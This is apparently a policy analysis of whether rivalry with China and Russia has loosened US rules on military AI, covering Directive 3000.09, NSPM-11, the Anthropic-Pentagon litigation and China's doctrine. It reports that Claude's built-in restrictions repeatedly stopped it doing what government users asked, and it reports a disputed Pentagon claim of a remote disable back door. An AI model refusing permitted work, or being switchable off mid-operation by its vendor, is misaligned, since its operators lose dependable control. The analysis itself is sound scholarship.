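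The dialogue had not produced any agreement to limit autonomous weapons, however, so the war could not have overridden one. Neither Kyiv nor Moscow had promised to keep an operator in control of every strike. If they had, each would have had to consider whether the other would break the promise in return, whether inspectors or allies would notice, and what support it might lose abroad. When agreements work, these considerations are the reason. Neither side faced them, so the war can't show whether they would have been enough. The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are better evidence on that question.

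The number of drones is also a poor measure of safety, because an army with a million piloted drones may keep more human control than one with a thousand drones that choose their own targets. To show that the war has reduced human control, one would need to know how the armies' instructions to their operators have changed since 2022 and whether commanders have dropped any check they used to require.

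Of the three competing powers, only Russia is fighting in Ukraine. A country resisting an invasion has much more to lose from a slow weapon than one preparing for a war that may never happen. In the race models, the invaded country's enmity is close to 1. The United States and China still have time for months of testing. The drone war is therefore a better guide to what they might do in a war with each other over Taiwan than to why they have not agreed on rules in peacetime.

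## Has the United States loosened its own rules to keep ahead?

The United States had limits on autonomous weapons that it could loosen, unlike the two armies fighting in Ukraine. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in 2024 the White House added rules for AI across the national security agencies. President Trump rescinded the 2024 rules in June 2026 and ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The timing of these changes fits the change of president better than it fits any known step by China or Russia.

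### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of the directive, distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. A homing missile fired at a column that an officer has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while the drone launched near the village is autonomous because it picks its own targets.

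The Pentagon has to design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but some of its practical requirements are fairly specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.

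The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, corrects the common belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy. With the right approvals and its lawyers' agreement, the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon that targets people, a type the ICRC wants to ban.

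Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon in two demanding reviews, one before formal development and one before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change so much that the old ones no longer cover it.

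The main exemption from this senior review is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, if they fire only at objects and an operator can stop them. The Phalanx gun would normally qualify when it shoots at missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that aren't weapons, so software that only advises an officer generally falls outside it.

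Weapons must be tested whether or not they need senior review. Testers must try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers change the system after its initial operational tests, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive's definitions allow for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks, because eliminating all risk would mean never firing the weapon.

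The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. On paper, the waiver doesn't cover the general testing requirements or the separate duty to carry out legal reviews.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained the phrase about human judgment, the two rounds of approval and the testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the revision did not radically change the policy and considered it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

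The revision was stricter in some respects. It added limits on the area of an attack to the existing limits on its timing, applied the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI to weapons, and required monitoring for changes that might call for more tests. It also set up a working group to support the senior reviewers.

The 2023 version was looser in other respects. The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. The new one also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked weapons located away from the base they protect, as one would expect from a military planning to use more drones. The 2012 waiver clause expressly excluded the legal review from what could be waived. The 2023 clause omits that exclusion, though the separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains.

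One change to the US rules is mostly a rewording, although it looks like a loosening. Under the 2012 rules, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft could avoid senior review only if it would not pick new targets by itself when its radio link failed. The current rules omit that condition, but they exempt a weapon as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would therefore still need senior review.

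Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, attributed the revision of the directive on autonomy in weapon systems to "dramatic advances in technology". She wanted the United States to remain the global leader in safety as well as in new systems, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (Edwards, 2023). Neither version of the directive names a rival state.

Apart from its wider exemptions, the directive was about as strict in 2023 as in 2012. By most measures the rivalry was much worse in 2023, since Russia had invaded Ukraine and Washington was restricting chip exports to China. If rivalry steadily wore down national rules, the directive should have become clearly weaker.

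### The 2024 memorandum

In October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. His stated reason was that the government had to adopt AI with "responsible speed" or risk "losing ground to strategic competitors", as quoted by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The quoted phrases don't name a country, but The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* described the memorandum as an effort to maintain any American advantage over China and other nations.

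The officials who wanted more speed also set limits in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which they published alongside the memorandum. The framework regulated three categories of use: prohibited, high-impact, and those affecting federal personnel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. It barred agencies from using AI in ways that would violate constitutional civil rights and from building a system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported.

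They also had to assess the risks of the AI systems they already had, and of every new system before using it. Each assessment had to consider whether AI was the right solution or a more traditional tool would do, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Military uses had to stay within a responsible human chain of command and follow the Political Declaration, the non-binding pledge on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

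The Biden administration evidently believed it could compete with China and restrict its own agencies at the same time. The restrictions might not have survived a serious crisis, but the rivalry didn't stop the White House from writing them, and it helped justify the memorandum they accompanied.

### Dominance and speed

Three days after taking office, President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The stated reasons were that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from ideological bias. The order names no rival. It required officials to identify any actions taken under Biden's main AI order of 2023 that stood in the way of the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. NSM-25 nevertheless remained in place for more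 than sixteen months.

The Pentagon's own strategy was much blunter. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He referred to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", but did not name China, Russia or any other country.

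Defence Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The trade-off Hegseth describes is almost exactly the one in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. He made it official policy and gave the race as the reason, so his statement is the best single piece of evidence that competition has lowered American standards.

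To carry this out, the strategy calls for troops to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Officials should approach risk as if the country were at war and remove "blockers", which include testing and certification as well as slow contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth again listed testing among the obstacles and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

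It is less clear how much this affects weapons. The strategy covers everything from office software to drone swarms, and an imperfect program for drafting letters poses little danger to civilians. But one of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09. Pentagon policy, not statute, requires the directive's senior review, so the board could perhaps waive it, although the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary.

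### Fewer testers, and less work on civilian harm

In May 2025 Hegseth had already cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks weapons, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. Earlier that year the Pentagon had begun closing its main offices for reducing civilian harm, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, even though Congress had written the centre into law.

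These cuts did not change the wording of Directive 3000.09 but made it harder to carry out. The directive makes the testing office responsible for standards for realistic tests, for judging whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and for approving the test plans of the largest programmes. With half the staff, the office can presumably examine fewer weapons, or examine them less closely. The civilian harm offices had helped commanders plan attacks and learn from mistakes, and their work would have mattered for autonomous weapons too.

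The race models suggest that competition weakens protection for civilians before it weakens reliability. The cuts to civilian harm work fit that pattern better than the cuts to testing do, but neither was specific to AI. Hegseth justified the testing cuts by saying that the office did redundant work that no law required. The administration was also shrinking much of the federal government at the time, and might have made the same cuts if the United States had no rival.

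### What NSPM-11 removed and kept

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and for making the government dependent on single vendors. Without naming any country, it then says that "competitors" were using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Its stated goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

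The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a more partisan reason. It calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops at risk of depending on one vendor.

A single sentence in NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the 2024 framework, with its prohibited uses and pre-deployment assessments. NSPM-11 has no comparable list of prohibited military uses, and it doesn't repeat the ban on automating the deployment of nuclear weapons. It does forbid the national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

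It keeps a good deal on reliability. Agencies must make sure that their AI systems have four properties:

- reliability, meaning that a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions
- robustness, meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some it wasn't designed for
- steerability, meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives
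- controllability, meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it

Agencies must also test their systems rigorously. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and the White House wants a test range for national security AI if the money is available. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for ensuring that AI use complies with the law and the Constitution.

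Some of what NSPM-11 removed may return in a new policy on governing AI in national security systems or in a classified annex, both of which officials had 90 days to produce. Restrictions in the annex could bind the Pentagon, but they would do little to reassure rivals or American voters, because people outside the government might not know about them.

### Guardrails removed, or mostly kept?

Privacy and civil liberties advocates read the memorandum as deregulation. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Senator Elizabeth Warren was pressing for an inquiry into whether the administration was moving too fast without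 adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

Other experts were more favorable, including two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, who wrote separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Under Biden, Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09 when it issued the 2023 version. He sees "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. He thinks keeping humans responsible is the right approach to governing military AI, and that the new language on accountability is consistent with Biden's memorandum. But he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy.

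Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off. The government depends on AI that it didn't build and can't easily replace, so it needs its own ways to check that AI. Biden's approach relied on voluntary tests by a civilian standards body, whereas Trump's brings the testing in-house and makes assurance a condition of contracts. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also welcomed the memorandum's calls for updated policies and more technical staff.

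Nguyen's point about joint requirements is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's strategy, which is five months older and explicitly prioritizes speed over avoiding the risk of imperfect alignment. If the Pentagon follows the President's memorandum, it will have to restore some of the caution that Hegseth told officials to give up.

The critics have the better argument about prohibitions. A general duty to make AI reliable doesn't replace a ban, because a perfectly reliable system can still do something the 2024 framework prohibited. Horowitz has the better argument about human responsibility, which survives nearly unchanged. The overall effect depends on how strictly agencies had applied the 2024 rules, which were only about three months old when the administration that wrote them left office.

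### The overdue update

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. In late July, Tan was still discussing what the update should contain. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new text by early December. It cleared both earlier versions for public release, so a secret update would be unusual but possible. Unless there is a secret replacement, the 2023 directive still applies.

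An update does not necessarily loosen the rules. Horowitz says people already expected one and that it makes sense given how fast the technology is changing. Clearer text could also help, Horowitz says, because the public now reads a document meant for officials. NSPM-11 also requires a review every year, which could keep the rules current but also gives the Pentagon a regular opportunity to relax them.

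The requirement most at risk is probably the one for new approvals after a major software change. Hegseth wants new AI models in service within 30 days of their release. A new model could easily alter how a weapon selects its targets, and the directive would then require two more rounds of senior approval and new tests. The Pentagon can't do all that in a month. It could leave the newest models out of its weapons, find a much faster way to review them, or drop the requirement. If it drops the repeat approvals but keeps the tests, it would look as though competition had eroded the rules. If it also drops duties that take almost no time, such as making the controls easy to understand, some other motive is more likely.

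### The Autonomous Warfare Command and Congress

The Pentagon has been reorganizing to field more drones. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

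The Pentagon will send the President its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin initial operations by 1 October, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States. Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in expensive armour.

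The new command is evidence of a build-up, but creating it doesn't breach any safeguard. Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons as the weapons' approvals specify, and that would apply to the head of this command. Officials outside the command grant those approvals. Still, a general whose job is to field drones quickly will have good reasons to ask those officials for waivers, and will be senior enough for them to take the requests seriously.

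Congress has some leverage, because a new combatant command must be authorized by law. Hegseth's team planned to confer with Congress by 31 December about the special powers it wants over purchasing and personnel. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. That might let much of the work go ahead, though not the full command.

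So far Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The 2024 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires it to report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither law specifies what the directive must contain. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised directive, once it exists, into defence legislation, along with the testing and accountability provisions of NSPM-11. This would protect the senior review from the Barrier Removal Board, which can't waive statutes. It would also stop the next president from cancelling the rules with one sentence, as happened to NSM-25.

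### Rivalry or a new president?

The 2024 framework counts as a loss of regulation, because it was in force and imposed specific duties until the President rescinded it. The new governance policy might restore some of those duties, but it is an unpublished promise and does not replace the rescinded rules. Directive 3000.09 does not count as a loss, because its text is apparently unchanged. The testing office is a partial loss, since the duty to test remains but fewer people are left to enforce it.

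The sharpest change came between October 2024, when Biden's officials wrote new limits, and January 2025, when Trump ordered a search for limits to remove. Neither China nor Russia is known to have done anything in those three months that would explain the reversal. NSPM-11 came much later, and domestic events seem to explain some of its timing too. Horowitz calls the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic the "obvious subtext" of NSPM-11's contract provisions. The rivalry grew over the longer period, as the requested drone budget shows, but it had also grown between 2012 and 2023 without much effect on the directive.

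Both administrations faced the same competitors and said that they had to stay ahead of them, but one concluded that this required rules and the other that it required fewer. The rivalry alone therefore can't explain why Trump's officials removed the rules. It could still have been necessary, if they did so only because they feared falling behind.

There are reasons to doubt that competition drove the loosening. Executive Order 14179 also applied to civilian agencies, which don't fight wars, and told the budget office to revise their AI rules within 60 days. The complaints about "ideological mandates" have nothing to do with speed and would make sense in a country without rivals. Even the military case for haste was partly about the Pentagon's own past performance. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under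 secretary for research, argued that the department had historically underused AI.

The comparison with civilian agencies is imperfect, because the administration sees civilian AI as part of the contest with China too. Hegseth's ranking of speed above alignment is also hard to explain unless he had a competitor in mind. Most plausibly, the change of administration ended the 2024 rules, and the rivalry made the Pentagon's replacement for them more tolerant of risk than it might otherwise have been. That effect is smaller than critics of an AI arms race usually claim.

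The Pentagon probably has better evidence. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading AI projects deploy their systems, and the Barrier Removal Board must know which requirements it has waived and why. If those records showed that the 2024 assessments had delayed a system by many months, and that officials compared the delay with a Chinese programme, the case that competition displaced regulation would be much stronger. If the assessments had caused almost no delay, competition would look more like a pretext for loosening the rules.

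## Have AI companies dropped limits on military use because of the rivalry?

Armed forces now buy the same general AI models as everyone else, and a company that sells one can use its contract to forbid uses that public rules allow, even in an autonomous weapon that Directive 3000.09 would permit. Chesterman observes that a few private companies decide what safeguards the most advanced models have, while states keep formidable powers over those companies.

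OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all loosened their terms for military customers. Google cited global competition when it did so, but the companies also wanted contracts, and the Pentagon was pressing its suppliers to accept fewer limits.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped the general ban on military use but still told customers not to use its models to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It did not cite a foreign rival as a reason for this partial loosening.

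Google's pledge dated from 2018, when its employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google then published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but a weapon could meet both conditions.

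Google's change is the clearest case of a company giving up a limit and citing competition between countries as a reason. But a company's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive. The change came two weeks after the inauguration of a president who wanted fewer limits on AI. That July, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One such agreement is unlikely to have been the motive for Google, whose parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. The prospect of a much larger military market is a more plausible motive, especially if a competitor would otherwise take it.

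Commercial motives are hard to separate from the rivalry, since the Pentagon's AI budget is large partly because of China. A company that drops a limit to win a contract may be responding to the rivalry indirectly, without considering it. But companies also compete for government contracts in countries that have no military rivals, so commercial interest alone could have led to both changes.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

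The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court, so the motives are much better documented. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

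In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

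Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk to national security, or treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without the limits.

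Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. According to The Soufan Center (2026), the government had previously applied that label only to non-American companies. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo. Soon afterwards, on 4 March, he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

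### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, so the company challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. They upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

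Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic could use a back door to disable Claude during an operation. Its lawyers retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties on Anthropic.

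The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for excluding Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

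The courts disagree partly about what Claude's refusals show. The incident government lawyers kept raising in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The version built for national security users has no safeguard that can intervene in real time. Its training could still lead it to refuse a request, but the same is true of any competing model, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before approving it. On the evidence Lin describes, Claude's unreliability justifies careful testing but is a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

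The government's better argument is about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the President, says an army faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander can't run an operation that way. But a government worried about this can buy from someone else, as Amodei had suggested.

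On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

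### Foreign rivals or command authority?

The government justified its actions almost entirely by citing its own authority. President Trump wrote that he would never let a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Neither announcement mentioned China, Russia or any other rival. Michael's memo identified Anthropic as the "hostile party". The appeals court likewise held that the President and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The war that made the judges reluctant to interfere in April was against Iran, not China or Russia.

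Rivalry is part of the background. Congress wrote the law at issue in California to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which describes military AI as a race, also includes the demand for "any lawful use". Officials who believed they were in a race might well have insisted on unrestricted access for the sake of speed.

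But the punishment makes little sense as a way to compete with China. A government mainly worried about falling behind would want to keep access to one of the best models, and Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Competition better explains Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he didn't carry out. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, so some officials evidently still wanted the company's technology.

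The US government would probably object to a supplier limiting its lawful use of a weapon even if it had no foreign rivals. The rivalry may have made the Pentagon less patient, but the reasons the Pentagon gave the courts would still apply without the rivalry. The dispute over Anthropic's two limits therefore does not meet the test for showing that the rivalry was the cause.

### Claude in the war with Iran

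The Soufan Center reports that American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran hours after Hegseth announced the ban. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* attributes the same information to unnamed sources and adds that the Pentagon has not said exactly how it used the model. Three people familiar with the Maven Smart System told the Washington Post that Claude was embedded in it, according to a report reprinted in The News International. Palantir builds Maven, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, and helps officers find targets and decide which to strike first.

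The scale of the campaign is better documented than Claude's role in it. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could before they had it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and said all were legitimate. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, news organizations reported destroyed civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. Nobody has publicly traced a mistaken strike to Claude, and outsiders can't tell whether it found targets, ranked them or only summarized reports.

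Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to RTÉ. If so, Maven is decision support, and neither of Anthropic's limits applied to it. Michael's memo said the contract clearly permitted the earlier operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. The limits that Anthropic risked its government business to keep would therefore not have slowed the bombing of Iran. The twenty seconds spent on each target in Gaza suggest that a rule for that kind of use would have to cover how long an officer spends checking each recommendation.

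### The contract clause in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. It requires the defense secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that agencies may do this for default, when the company has broken the contract, or for convenience, without alleging any fault.

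One of those policies requires contract clauses ensuring that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it or materially change it. A ban on secret off switches is sensible for any army, whoever its rivals are. It is less clear whether a written limit on use that the supplier has no technical means to enforce counts as a capability to "prevent use". Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. On that reading, a supplier could lose its contracts for insisting on terms like Anthropic's, even if it never touched the software after delivery.

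The clause would make companies cautious even if agencies seldom used it. So would the appeals ruling, which expands the range of activities that count as a supply-chain risk, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology industry association CCIA. CCIA and other industry groups supported Anthropic in court, as did some OpenAI and Google employees in a personal capacity. Their employers had more to gain from Anthropic's absence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic's collapsed, and xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, according to Fortune (2026). In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

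### Private limits in place of public rules

A supplier's limits restrain an army only while the army needs that supplier. Hegseth could refuse Anthropic's terms because he had other vendors, and his position would have been much weaker if they had all insisted on the same limits. No company can count on the others to do so, since each gains when another refuses the army's terms. The race models describe a similar temptation, but here the competitors are companies, and the buyer can reward whichever one accepts the fewest limits.

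Private limits are also easy to withdraw and hard to monitor. Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected its terms. The limits do have some value, because the people who build a model may know better than its users where it fails. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, and the public learned more about the Pentagon's intentions from the dispute over it than from most official documents. But there are good reasons not to want even careful executives setting the rules of war, since they answer to shareholders and their successors may choose a military contract over the limits.

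Critics of the designation largely agree that the rules should come from elsewhere. Judge Lin said that the proper limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were not for her court to decide, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that objects to how the government treated Anthropic, wants Congress to set them. Nguyen also thinks Congress should set the limits, because otherwise the administration would decide what a model may do by interpreting "lawful" itself. A contract for "all lawful uses" could then allow a model to guide an autonomous weapon that targets people, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't rule that out.

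## Do China and Russia put advantage ahead of rules?

American officials have left an unusually full record of how they argue about military AI. The Pentagon published its directive on autonomous weapons, and the lawsuit over Anthropic's limits brought internal memos before a judge. China and Russia publish speeches, plans and papers for the United Nations, but almost none of the rules their own forces follow. Both governments say openly that they want a military advantage from AI, but it is much harder to find out whether they gave up any rules to get one.

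### What "intelligentized warfare" means

Chinese official texts describe the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as three overlapping processes. Mechanization supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization links them through data networks, and intelligentization adds AI. Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in a 2017 speech to the Communist Party's congress, according to Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Under the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the PLA was to pursue all three processes together, and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces.

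China's broader national AI plan, also from 2017, aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it concerns industry and research, though it includes instructions for officials to apply AI to military command, war games and weapons. The 2030 goal is not a deadline for fielding any weapon.

The PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick considers the term purposely vague. Its broader doctrine is better known. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe system destruction warfare, a theory in which the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. Against a fleet, for instance, software might combine satellite images, radar and intercepted radio signals to identify the ship that relays data to the others, and missiles would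 then hit it. An officer could still approve the strike. Much of what Chinese strategists want from AI is therefore decision support and target recognition, which the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would barely affect.

Bresnick finds that Chinese leaders and strategists believe AI could help the PLA catch up with the United States or pass it. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

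### What the PLA asks for and what it has

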